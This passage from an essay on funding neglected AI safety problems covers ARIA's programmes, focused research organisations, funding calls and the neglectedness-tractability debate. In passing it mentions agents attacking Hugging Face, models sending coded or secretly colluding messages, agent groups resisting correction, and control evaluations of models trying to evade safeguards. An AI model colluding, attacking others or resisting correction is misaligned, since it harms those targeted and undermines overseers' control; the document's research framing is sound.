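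The work on theory shows how a programme director can combine disciplines. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 theory teams, including university groups and independent researchers, with expertise ranging from probability to category theory (abstract mathematics about how structures fit together). ARIA wanted them to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages that people and AI systems would use to write models, specifications and certificates. Ordinary grants would more likely have led each team to publish its own papers in its own notation.

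Much of the rest of the programme changed course:

| Part | Original plan | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory, software and interfaces | Build the languages and tools | Went ahead, with a wider scope and more money |
| Social integration | Recruit social scientists and lawyers to study who sets the specifications and how people govern the technology | Continues as part of the tools work |
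| Machine learning | Give one non-profit £18 million to train AI to use the tools | ARIA cancelled it in 2025 |
| Uses in physical systems | Fund early projects, then a second phase | The early projects continued, but ARIA cancelled the second phase |
| Cybersecurity | No separate part | ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million |

The machine-learning grant would have used about 30% of the budget. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, and applications were about to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would win, because ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he was about to pay for. It hadn't occurred to him that he could stop until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it. The chief executive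 agreed on a call.

After spending a year preparing an £18 million award, ARIA moved the money to the tools. A committee might well have made the award anyway. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on the physical uses. One of the programme's teams interviewed more than 80 people about drug supply chains. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that these first projects would run to their scheduled end and that a few might be extended.

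The programme's purpose changed along with its parts. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple in 2026, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Teams in the latest cybersecurity call work in eight-week cycles to build software with machine-checked proofs, and a central team of testers attacks what they build. This is probably a better use of the money in 2026, but people can now rely on ARIA much less to make the case for gatekeepers. Because directors have the authority to drop failing projects, ARIA can also stop working on the problems those projects were meant to solve.

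### Scaling Trust

ARIA's other relevant programme is closer to the problem of interacting agents. Scaling Trust, which Alex Obadia directs, has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate, negotiate and check one another securely on people's behalf. (ARIA also took part in the $10 million call for multi-agent research in June 2026.)

It has three tracks. The first is the Arena, a place for open competitions that test what AI systems can do in multi-agent settings. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) advertised a contract to design and build it, worth up to £10 million and lasting up to three years, and ARIA's *Scaling Trust* gave the third quarter of 2026 as the planned launch. The other two tracks fund open-source tools and fundamental research. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered £100,000 to £3 million per project, and planned for four to six tool-building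 teams, three research centres and four to twelve smaller research teams. ARIA now accepts applications continuously and reviews them every quarter.

ARIA doesn't intend the Arena mainly for safety, although it sounds like the shared test environment that surveys of the field repeatedly recommend. ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs* state that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals focused too much on safety will be at a disadvantage. ARIA refers applicants with such proposals to Safeguarded AI, which now concentrates on tools and cybersecurity.

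The difference matters because agents that securely agreed to keep petrol prices high would do very well in a coordination competition unless it also tested for harm to drivers. The Arena's designers could add such a test with little extra work once the environment exists, and a safety researcher who wants one should probably ask them before building a rival.

### Focused research organisations

A programme manager usually leaves researchers in their own universities and companies, while a focused research organisation (FRO) brings them together in one institution. Adam Marblestone and others proposed FROs in *Nature* in 2022 as a kind of non-profit start-up for research bottlenecks. Marblestone had co-founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that launches FROs, in 2021.

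*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025) describes a typical FRO as a team of 10 to 30 full-time employees with $20–50 million and three to seven years to work. The team makes a tool, dataset or method that other researchers can use, such as an imaging system that would cut the cost of mapping the brain's wiring a hundredfold. From the start, its leaders plan how to pass the product to a permanent foundation, a government body or a company when the FRO ends.

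Academic labs and companies have little reason to do this work. The Federation of American Scientists points out that academic careers discourage large teams and projects unlikely to yield publications, while companies can't profit from something they give away. The same problem applies to testing several safeguards together.

A team of 20 working for five years provides 100 person-years of work on one product, far more than a typical grant buys. That's also a lot to commit to a plan that may be wrong. Convergent's first FROs often copied DARPA's practice of writing exact targets into contracts years ahead, and Marblestone and Gamick say this worked badly. They now prefer a fixed overall aim, points at which the team may abandon the project, and near-term goals that the team revises several times a year.

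Convergent Research finds suitable projects by asking scientists what tool or dataset would unblock their whole field. Its *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0* (2025) links each research bottleneck to the tools that might remove it, and each tool to organisations already working on it. Marblestone and Gamick guess that science lacks 100 to 200 capabilities that an FRO could supply. A similar map would suit AI safety better than another list of papers because it would start with what is missing, though it would still omit any bottleneck that none of the scientists mentioned.

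Convergent has launched about a dozen FROs, and some of their work is useful for AI safety. For example, Convergent supports Lean, a language that mathematicians use to write proofs a computer can check, and which could also help make software secure. An FRO devoted to AI safety came closest to being launched in 2025, when Convergent and ARIA ran a residency. They chose five teams from nearly 100 applications, including one that wanted to build what Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium* called "hardware for trustworthy AI". ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) announced that two other teams had launched: Meridial, with £14 million to map living brains, and Echo Labs, with £7 million to forecast changes in ecosystems. The hardware team may still find other funding. Marblestone and Gamick say that Convergent is looking into what FROs could do about controlling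 AI systems.

### Which problems fit?

Both models work best when someone can describe the result in advance, producing it takes several disciplines, and the work has an end.

| Problem | Can someone specify the result? | Does it need many disciplines? | Does the work end? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interacting agents | Yes, a shared test environment | Yes | Building it does, but testing new agents doesn't |
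| Joint failure of safeguards | Yes, a set of attacks and a way to measure shared failures | Mostly branches of computer science | The same |
| Gradual disempowerment | Partly, a set of indicators | Yes | A first dataset does, but watching for change doesn't |
| AI doing philosophy | Hardly | Yes | Nobody could tell |

A test environment for agents passes most clearly. A director could even set numerical targets for it. Suppose dangerous cooperation starts in one run out of 20,000, as in the illustration of how the agents' message board began. Engineers would need about 60,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of observing it at least once (1 − 0.99995^60,000 ≈ 0.95). They can work out what that many runs would cost and whether the environment can handle them. The agents would have to come from several developers, though, and neither a programme director nor an FRO can compel a company to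 supply them.

The problem of safeguards failing together also suits an FRO, but may not need an FRO's budget. A few hundred attempted attacks could be enough, so the main expense is making them realistic and getting access to each company's safeguards. A programme manager could pay one group to attack many developers' safeguards with the same methods. ARIA's central testers will do something similar for the components in its cybersecurity projects, and could notice if several teams' proofs rest on the same mistaken assumption.

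An FRO could do part of the work on gradual disempowerment. It could collect figures on, say, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and develop indicators from them in five years, but it couldn't settle who should act on the indicators. Ammann keeps a related question in Safeguarded AI's social research, namely whether institutions can absorb the technology without losing the channels that keep them broadly aligned with human interests. That is close to the central worry about gradual disempowerment, but it's one question in one part of a programme whose newest projects concern cybersecurity.

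Philosophy probably fails the test. A director who promised an AI system that reasons well about population ethics could not show that they had kept the promise, and would have an incentive to redefine it as something measurable. Some useful parts of the work would pass. For instance, a team could write thousands of arguments with hidden flaws and measure whether models find them, even when the flawed argument is the more persuasive one. This would be worth funding, provided nobody mistook a high score for philosophical competence. Dai's harder questions seem better suited to long-term funding for a few people, with no promised product.

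### One person's bet

Both models depend heavily on a few people being right. For example, Safeguarded AI's theory work rests on what Ammann calls a bet that category theory can provide a common foundation for many kinds of model. Its eighteen teams share that premise, so they could all fail for the same reason. If the bet has, say, a 40% chance of being right, and the languages won't work without it, funding more teams can't raise the chance of success above 40%.

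An agency can reduce this risk by giving its directors very different programmes. A director who notices a mistake can also correct it faster than a committee could. Dalrymple corrected his plan when AI progressed faster than he had expected. But a colleague had to point out that he could stop the machine-learning grant, which suggests that a director needs colleagues who are willing to question the plan.

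Directors may also favour engineering, because it produces things they can demonstrate before their terms end. Safeguarded AI includes social scientists, so this funding model doesn't exclude them. Still, ARIA put its new money into cybersecurity partly because results come quickly there. A funder that relied only on programme managers and FROs would probably get excellent test environments but very little work on what would count as a good future.

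Fixed terms are also a problem because people take knowledge with them when they leave. ARIA argues that term limits create urgency and bring in new ideas. The first handover in its Safeguarded AI programme was about as easy as a handover can be, because Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. The end of the programme in 2027 will be harder. Ammann says her open questions include who will maintain the open-source tools.

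Whoever commissions a test environment should find a permanent host for it at the start, as FROs try to do for their products. Developers release new models every few months, and an environment that closes when its contract ends can't test the next ones. In Britain the AI Security Institute would be a natural choice, since it already tests advanced models, but it would need money to run the environment and a mandate to keep doing so.

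## What can a request for proposals achieve?

A funder can publish a request for proposals (RFP), or funding call, if it knows which problem it wants solved. It doesn't need to know roughly what to build, as a programme manager does. The funder lists some topics and invites researchers to suggest projects. A call can reach people the funder has never heard of and costs much less to run than an institute, but it doesn't give anyone lasting responsibility for a problem.

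The most relevant example is the $10 million call for research on interacting agents, which opened on 11 June 2026. Google DeepMind, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, a science philanthropy, launched it with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

### From topics to awards

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* names four priority areas:

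- **Sandboxes and testbeds:** realistic environments in which researchers can safely study large groups of advanced agents and compare methods.
- **The science of agent networks:** how the properties of individual agents shape what a group does, and how to predict when a group will gain new abilities.
- **Agent infrastructure:** testing and strengthening the systems that agents use to identify themselves, build reputations and make commitments.
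- **Oversight and control:** detecting collusion, tracing a failure back to the agents that caused it, and intervening.

The call draws on three papers, all from its own funders: Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety*, ARIA's thesis for its Scaling Trust programme, and the report by Hammond and colleagues on multi-agent risks. This makes the call coherent, but a researcher who thinks all three misunderstand the problem may find it harder to get funding.

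Eligibility rules narrow the field further. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, only non-profit institutions can lead a project, though companies can join as partners. Independent researchers anywhere can apply if a non-profit manages the award. Grants last one or two years and come in two tiers, up to $300,000 and $300,000 to $1 million. If every project received its tier's maximum, $10 million would fund ten large projects or 33 small ones.

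The call is unusually detailed about what it won't fund: work on a single agent's safety, contributions that are purely philosophical or about policy, technical work to reduce inequality in who can deploy powerful agents, and "toy systems", such as simple games that researchers can't credibly connect to real agents. The table of profits for two fishing agents wouldn't qualify by itself. A researcher would have to show the same result among many agents with tools and long-term memory.

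Another exclusion covers solutions that need one party to control every agent, such as a monitor that works only because OpenAI runs all the agents, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face. This makes sense because OpenAI has the means and a strong reason to build such a monitor itself.

Reviewers then judge the remaining proposals on scientific quality, feasibility, cost and the team's expertise, among other things. They also ask whether some failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. This question is useful to a funder interested in unowned problems, because an excellent proposal can still describe work that a company would have done anyway.

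Applications closed on 8 August, with decisions due in the autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation had announced no winners by early October 2026, so the call can't yet be judged by its projects.

### Which of the four problems would other calls fund?

In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million in five months on technical safety research. *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered funding that ranged from small sums for model access to seed money for new organisations. The funder's guide (Open Philanthropy, 2025) describes 21 research areas, with stars marking its favourites and daggers marking topics it would hold to a high bar. The starred areas include control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold against a model that tries to get round them. The awards include two grants to the computer scientist Huan Sun, according to a university notice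 reproduced by Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has published more about its results. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. It said the fund had reached £27 million and that a second round would follow that summer. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that they cover fields as different as economics, cognitive science and cryptography. The institute's scientists mentor the funded researchers.

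Some calls focus on politics and society. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, and applications close on 23 October 2026. Astralis is partnering with Macroscopic Ventures, the Cooperative AI Foundation's main funder. In September, Humanity AI (2026) announced $10 million for American non-profits whose projects let communities shape how AI affects education, work and culture.

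The table gives a rough judgement of how well each of the four main problems fits what these funders ask for.

| Call | AI doing philosophy | Interacting agents | Gradual disempowerment | Joint failure of safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 multi-agent call | No, unless it has a technical part | Yes | Mostly no | Only for groups of agents |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Unlikely | Partly, such as coded messages between models | Unlikely | Plausibly, as control evaluations |
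| Alignment Project | Possibly, as alignment theory | Plausibly, through game theory | Unlikely | Plausibly |
| Middle powers | No | Only as a question of governance | Partly, through work on unchecked power | Unlikely |
| Humanity AI | No | No | Partly, through work and culture | No |

Gradual disempowerment overlaps with several calls but fits none of them well. A British economist who wanted to build indicators of lost influence couldn't apply to Humanity AI, and the middle-powers call is more about the influence of countries than that of their citizens. The UK's earlier systemic safety grants may have been a closer fit. The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes seed grants of up to £200,000 for protecting social systems and critical infrastructure from AI-related risks.

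Research on how safeguards fail together faces a different difficulty. Several funders might well pay for a good project, but none of these calls features the topic, so a researcher has to think of it first and then present it as something else.

### Short grants and fixed deadlines

Schmidt Sciences expects research in the later priority areas to build on the earlier ones, and says that a lack of realistic test environments is holding the whole subject back. Yet its call invites proposals in all four areas at once. If a test environment takes a year to build, a two-year project that depends on it has one year left, and a one-year project has none. Schmidt Sciences tries to reduce this problem by encouraging collaboration and letting applicants in other areas request the environments they need, whereas a programme manager could have commissioned the environments first.

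Schmidt Sciences also pays for long projects one year at a time, and later payments depend partly on progress. This makes hiring harder, because a university with only one year's money may be unable to offer a researcher a two-year job. The funder says annual payments let it adapt quickly when conditions change, and it will consider paying several years in advance if a university's rules require it. ARIA's cancelled machine-learning grant shows that flexibility can be valuable, but cancelling a grant before making it is much less disruptive than withdrawing a researcher's second year of pay.

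The Cooperative AI Foundation's support for students has also become less generous. For 2026, its top-ranked PhD fellows could receive up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years, according to the foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). The 2027 fellowship lasts one year, with a chance to extend it, and doesn't cover tuition or living expenses. Fellows get $7,000 for computing and conferences and $600 for wellbeing and productivity. The money may now help more students, but a student without other funding couldn't use it to start a PhD.

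A fixed deadline can also come at a bad time. Agents attacked Hugging Face about halfway through the application period for the June call. Anderson's review of that incident and others appeared on 26 August, more than two weeks after applications closed. A second round could make much better use of what people learned that summer.

### Are there enough good applicants?

A funding call can fail because too few people know how to do the work, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's unspent grant budget in 2024 suggests. But a low success rate alone doesn't prove such a shortage. Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that 19 of more than 300 applicants won grants, or about 6%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been excellent, and the funder may have run out of money.

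Student interest in cooperative AI now looks healthy, although a first-year student can't lead a million-dollar project. The Cooperative AI Foundation says the fellows it selected for extra support in 2026 were in the top 1% of applicants, which implies roughly 200 or more applicants if it selected at least two fellows.

Funders can attract newcomers by keeping the first application short. Open Philanthropy asked for only 300 words and encouraged people who had barely thought about its topics to apply. Astralis says its first form should take under an hour for someone who already has a project idea. Suppose 400 people apply and a full proposal takes 20 hours, so they spend 8,000 hours in total if everyone writes one. If everyone first spends an hour on a short form and the funder invites 80 full proposals, the total falls to 2,000 hours. Reviewers save time too, although they may reject an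 unusual idea that needed more than 300 words to explain.

This matters particularly for cross-cutting problems, because newcomers from other disciplines often have to find partners before they can write a full proposal. The June call gave them about eight weeks, which gave established groups with a half-written plan a considerable advantage.

### Who decides what belongs?

An unusual project may struggle to get funding even if the funder officially welcomes it. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security says that proposals within the subject but outside its listed work face "a significantly higher bar". Coefficient Giving's guidance, as reproduced by Granted AI, says applicants who know the broad outlook behind its AI grants will probably have better odds. That favors people who are already in the funder's social or professional circles.

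The funders have reasonable replies. Coefficient Giving expects many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff, and Schmidt Sciences describes the questions in its call as guidance rather than a complete list. Clear boundaries also save applicants and funders time, as the Cooperative AI Foundation learned from its very broad call in 2024.

The boundaries are more of a problem when several funders draw them in the same places. Coefficient Giving has run separate calls for technical safety and governance, though its *Request for Proposals* on governance includes technical work that supports governance. A project that combines computer simulations with the study of political institutions might therefore qualify, but the applicants have to decide which half to emphasise. The June call excludes some subjects on the grounds that people are pursuing them elsewhere or that they form a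 separate agenda. Those reasons may be correct, but they don't ensure that another funder has money for the excluded subjects.

Wider calls would probably just attract many irrelevant proposals. A small call on each missing topic seems better. A call on how safeguards fail together could be quite cheap, provided developers gave the researchers access.

### When a developer pays

Google sells AI agents, and its research laboratory and charity are helping to fund research on how agents go wrong. Researchers who hope for another grant may avoid embarrassing Google even if nobody asks them to. The funders of the June call consider applications jointly, and whichever funder pays for a project can add its own conditions. Google DeepMind therefore has some influence over which projects are chosen and on what terms.

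A developer's interests could also affect which questions a call covers. For example, the June call mentions A2A, a set of rules that lets agents from different companies communicate. Google introduced A2A in 2025 and later gave it to the non-profit Linux Foundation. The call is for work that tests and strengthens existing infrastructure of this kind, and it discourages replacements because widely used systems are hard to displace. That is a good reason, and a researcher could still use the money to expose serious flaws in A2A. But keeping A2A is also convenient for Google, and outsiders can't tell whether that influenced the decision.

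The Alignment Project separates payment from selection more clearly. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, and says its money doesn't influence selection, which the UK AI Security Institute runs. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the fund. The separation isn't complete. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Zico Kolter among the project's expert advisers, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A strict rule on conflicts of interest would address this kind of connection, though it isn't evidence of favouritism, and Kolter is a respected researcher in the field.

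Developers argue that outsiders should do some of this research and that somebody has to pay for it. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says no single laboratory can make groups of agents safe alone, and that a diverse research community helps keep safety standards transparent. OpenAI similarly wants independent teams to explore ideas that may not fit any one company's plans. Refusing the money would have a real cost. If the Alignment Project's first 60 grants used the whole £27 million, they averaged £450,000 each, and OpenAI's share paid for about 12 of them. (The average would be lower if the institute kept some money for the second round.)

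Developers have also funded work on groups of agents through their industry body. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in grants, including a project on decentralised oversight of networks of agents. The interests of developers and the public largely align on this subject, because companies don't want their agents to attack each other's customers. Their interests conflict more when research might show that a company should delay a product or redesign it at great expense.

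Accepting developers' money is probably right if the developers have no power over which projects win or what researchers publish. The June call could easily add another safeguard because it has several funders. Schmidt Sciences or ARIA could pay for any project that examines Google's products, and Google could pay for others.

### Signs that a field will last

Early figures mostly measure interest. The Cooperative AI Foundation spent $134,175 on a 2023 contest to build cooperative agents, which attracted 672 submissions from 117 teams. That is a lot of participation for the money, but many of those teams may have since moved on to other contests.

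Funders would get better evidence by tracking both funded and narrowly rejected applicants after the grants end. Suppose a funder used a call to fund 20 research leaders and narrowly rejected another 20. Three years after the grants end, 14 of the first group and nine of the second still work on the problem. This suggests that the call added about five people, not 14. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, so funders would need to combine results from several calls. They would also have to keep in touch with applicants they rejected, which few have much reason to do.

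Funding from other sources would also be a good sign, especially if universities created permanent posts or a new funder supported the work without the original funders. Another good sign would be if people who never received a grant from the call kept using a test environment. It would be less encouraging if the same few funders had to renew every project.

For interacting agents, the most useful measure of a request's success is whether developers change what they do. Anderson found hardly any tests of groups of agents in developers' system cards in August 2026, which provides a baseline. Two-year grants awarded that autumn would end in late 2028. If system cards then report results from environments that the request paid for, including tests with rival companies' agents, the research will have reached the people who can act on it. Hundreds of papers that cite only one another would be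 a much weaker result.

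## Does neglect show that a problem is intractable?

A funding call is only worth running if more people and money would help with the problem. Effective altruists, who look for ways to do the most good with money and careers, often treat a shortage of existing work as a reason to expect that more work would help a lot. But a shortage could also mean that capable people tried the problem, made no progress and gave up.

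### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual way to compare problems is to multiply three factors:

good done per extra person or dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

According to *ITN framework* (2022), a reference page on the subject, Holden Karnofsky first developed the approach around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on setting priorities, gave it a mathematical form in 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adopts the mathematical version:

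- Importance is how much good it would do to solve each 1% of the problem.
- Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra person or dollar increases those resources.

Suppose two problems are equally important, and doubling the staff on either would solve 10% of it. The first has ten people, so ten recruits would solve 10% of it, or 1% each. The second has 1,000 people, so it would take 1,000 recruits to solve 10%, or 0.01% each. A recruit to the neglected problem therefore does a hundred times as much good.

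The advantage of working on a neglected problem depends on diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities, so those who join later achieve less. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that the expected benefits of research often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each doubling of resources adds about the same benefit.

Uncertainty about difficulty can produce this pattern. Suppose a problem might take anywhere from one to a million years of one person's work, and each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely. Each doubling of total effort, whether from 10 years to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000, then has about a 5% chance of being the one that solves the problem (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.05).

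The pattern can fail when hardly anyone has started. *Against neglectedness* (2017) points out that the formula gives no answer for a problem with no resources, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. *A cause can be too neglected*, which is about obscure animal welfare problems, notes that the first people to work on a problem have no experts to learn from and may have to build an organisation entirely from beginners. The first few recruits may therefore achieve less than the next few.

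### When neglect is a bad sign

80,000 Hours says neglect is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for neglecting the problem. Its example is ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health in some way. Few research institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think it would be very hard.

In *Neglectedness is not enough* (2023), Victor Matta argues that neglect counts in a problem's favour only if its cause has nothing to do with tractability. He says that academics' own disciplines would reward them for progress on international cooperation or institutional decision-making, and that governments would want to use the results. He concludes that if these subjects are still neglected, they are probably intractable.

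How much neglect should lower our hopes of solving a problem depends on how often people neglect problems they could solve. Suppose 100 out of 200 problems are tractable, so a problem picked at random has a 50% chance of being tractable. Suppose also that people neglect 80 of the 100 intractable ones.

| Tractable problems that people neglect | All neglected problems | Chance that a neglected problem is tractable |
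| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 out of 100 | 110 | 27% |
| 70 out of 100 | 150 | 47% |

In the first row, institutions are fairly good at spotting problems they can solve, so neglect is a serious warning that a problem may be intractable. In the second row, they miss so many solvable problems that neglect is almost no evidence about tractability.

Nobody has measured the real rate for AI safety. It is probably higher for cross-cutting problems than for ordinary ones, because grant panels can mark down mixed proposals and leaders may not see obscure problems. Matta's argument is also weaker for cross-cutting problems, because there may be no single discipline that rewards the person who solves them.

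Even a 27% chance that a neglected problem is tractable wouldn't be a good reason to give up on it. If progress follows the logarithmic pattern, a recruit to that problem still does about 5.5 times as much good in expectation (10 × 0.273 ÷ 0.5) as a recruit to an equally important problem with a 50% chance of being tractable and ten times as many staff. The expected benefits would be equal only if people neglected about four in every 100 tractable problems, which would require institutions to be remarkably good at finding them. Start-up costs could reduce the advantage, but only large ones would remove it.

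This calculation treats problems as either tractable or not. Thomas Kwa argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) that tractability usually varies less than people suppose. He assumes that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. One doubling would solve a problem ten times as tractable. A problem one-tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. He thinks people could do better than that on most very hard problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

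Kwa makes an exception for problems that nobody knows how to attack. Physicists don't work on teleportation, for example, because nobody can see how to begin, given current physics. A commenter on his post replied that extreme neglect is often a sign that a problem is of this kind or has some more mundane obstacle. The commenter had once assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and rejected it after finding no organisation to fund.

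It therefore helps to find out why people neglect a particular problem. As before, suppose people neglect 70 of the 100 tractable problems and 80 of the 100 intractable ones. Suppose also that researchers tried and abandoned 5 of the neglected tractable problems and 50 of the neglected intractable ones, and that nobody seriously tried the rest. An abandoned problem then has only a 9% chance of being tractable (5 ÷ 55), while an untried one has a 68% chance (65 ÷ 95). These numbers are invented and exaggerate the contrast, but a history of serious failed attempts is much better evidence that a problem is intractable than the fact that nobody is working on it.

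### Dickens: too hard, too many and too little time

Michael Dickens has a different reason for pessimism. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (November 2025), he gives what he calls an incomplete list of eight problems that would remain if people solved alignment: misuse, AI that takes animals into account, AI welfare, extreme suffering caused by conflict, gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment, malevolent people and moral error.

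Dickens thinks ordinary research won't solve these problems if AI transforms the world within the next decade. He compares them to philosophical problems on which people have made "depressingly little progress in 300 years". He also thinks failing to solve even one could be catastrophic, and that most research addresses only one.

If research gives each of the eight problems an independent 50% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all eight is about 0.4% (0.5⁸). A programme that raised one problem's chance to 90% would increase the chance of solving all eight to only 0.7%. Raising every problem's chance to 60% would increase it to 1.7%, even though each would gain only 10 percentage points instead of 40.

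Dickens therefore looks for approaches that would help with everything at once:

- Research could look for topics that bear on all the problems.
- Governments could pause the development of the most advanced AI until people know how to solve them.
- Developers could stop at roughly human-level AI and use it to help, which would still require a pause before an intelligence explosion.
- Researchers could try to make a future superintelligence more likely to solve the problems itself.

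He prefers a pause, though he doubts that people can achieve one and isn't certain it would help. Most people don't care much about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, so they might use the extra time for other things. He has more doubts about relying on superintelligence. An AI system that worked out the right ethics would also have to act on it, even when people wanted something else. He gives the example of factory farming, which he says continues even though nearly all moral philosophers agree it is wrong.

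One commenter thought Dickens had grouped together very different kinds of problems. The commenter considered them solvable, often through governance rather than research, except for moral error and the philosophical side of AI welfare. The commenter did think gradual disempowerment was hard and would take campaigns to address. This is a good objection, because three centuries of slow progress in philosophy are a poor guide to how long it would take to write rules on misuse or a plan for unemployment.

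Another commenter observed that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers, social scientists and other scholars to work on these problems, and that none has. Work on that scale might still fail, but the results so far don't show that it would, because no one has seriously tried.

A third reply was that alignment should come first because a superintelligence with good enough values would solve the remaining problems itself. The answer in the thread was that people use "alignment" to mean either AI that works out what is ethical and does it, or AI that does what people want. Almost everyone works on the second, which is also the sense used here, and it doesn't solve the other problems. Someone suggested that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs his own company, was pursuing the first, but his company had published no alignment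 research that could confirm this.

The calculation also shows where Dickens's argument is vulnerable. If not all the problems have to be solved, or if partial solutions prevent much of the harm, then progress on one is worth having by itself. A society that stops an AI-enabled coup but handles digital minds badly is better off than one that fails at both. His preferred remedy, a pause, would give researchers more time, but someone would still have to do the research he wants people to put second. He makes a better case for adding work on a pause than for giving up direct research.

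### Wentworth: looking under the streetlight

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the field mostly chooses easy problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he compares researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when people can't check the answer. She correctly sees that she is making no progress and moves to another field. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems. He produces some small results, so he continues and funders support him. Wentworth doesn't think Bob has come closer to solving any problem that matters for survival, but Bob has visible results, and it's very hard to measure whether they matter.

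This process could change a field quickly, even if nobody decides that the easy problems are more important. If 100 people start on each kind of problem, and each year 80% leave the hard one and 20% leave the easy one, after two years 4 people remain on the hard problem and 64 on the easy one.

Wentworth adds that newcomers often turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to approach it, then find a reason to work on something simpler. Company leaders may similarly adopt whichever view of AI risk best fits their wish to build AI quickly. Wentworth mostly assumes that the field works on the wrong problems, and says he isn't trying to persuade people who disagree. He also concedes that, under the selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones.

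His view implies that people abandoned some problems because they were hard, which is awkward for anyone who thinks neglect is a good sign. But on his account, neglect shows that a problem was intractable for the people who tried it, not that it is too hard for everyone. In his experience, people with roughly the technical background of a postdoctoral physicist often see ways to begin, and he blames recruitment from university effective altruism clubs for bringing in too few of them.

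In the main reply in the discussion, a commenter compared alignment with earlier work on language. For years, some language and vision researchers dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that avoided the real question of meaning. But training larger networks turned out to be a major step towards more general abilities. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and almost nobody noticed an important paper on how models improve with scale. Work that seems to avoid the hard problem can therefore make progress on it, and capable people can overlook a promising approach.

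Wentworth accepted part of this, but said people can often tell that a piece of work won't lead to the hard problem. His test is whether it would still be useful after researchers had solved the rest of the problem and AI had changed in ways nobody can predict. Both sides thought interpretability might pass, though Wentworth guessed the field would need about ten times as long as it probably has. They disagreed about AI oversight methods such as debate, which Wentworth considers close to useless for systems much more intelligent than people.

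The history of language models shows that easy work sometimes leads to progress on hard problems, but not which easy work will. Researchers remember the approaches that succeeded, and the same commenter thinks at least 90% of papers at a leading machine-learning conference contribute nothing to general intelligence. Wentworth's test is a reasonable way to choose between projects, provided the people applying it know the research they reject, and another commenter complained that critics like Wentworth often don't.

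Difficulty also doesn't explain every case of neglect. Testing whether three safeguards fail together looks easier than many problems that attract whole teams, and it would produce clear results. People seem to neglect it for institutional reasons.

### What happened when neglected problems got staff

The best check on these arguments is what happened when people funded a problem that others had ignored. Until 2024, few people worked on AI welfare as their main job. Since then, Eleos has done a welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4, and in August 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare.

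These are real results for such a small effort, but they address only the easy part of the problem. They let a company act cautiously without knowing whether its models can suffer, and nobody has found a reliable way to tell. Dickens calls Anthropic's work on such problems a "weak effort". A few people working for two years were unlikely to settle what consciousness is, so we can't tell from the record whether a larger effort would.

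Multi-agent safety has had more money for longer, since the Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021. Researchers have built shared benchmarks such as GovSim, tested models for secret collusion and shown that groups of agents can resist correction. This is clear progress on a subject with few established methods, and it makes it hard to believe that people neglected the subject because it was intractable.

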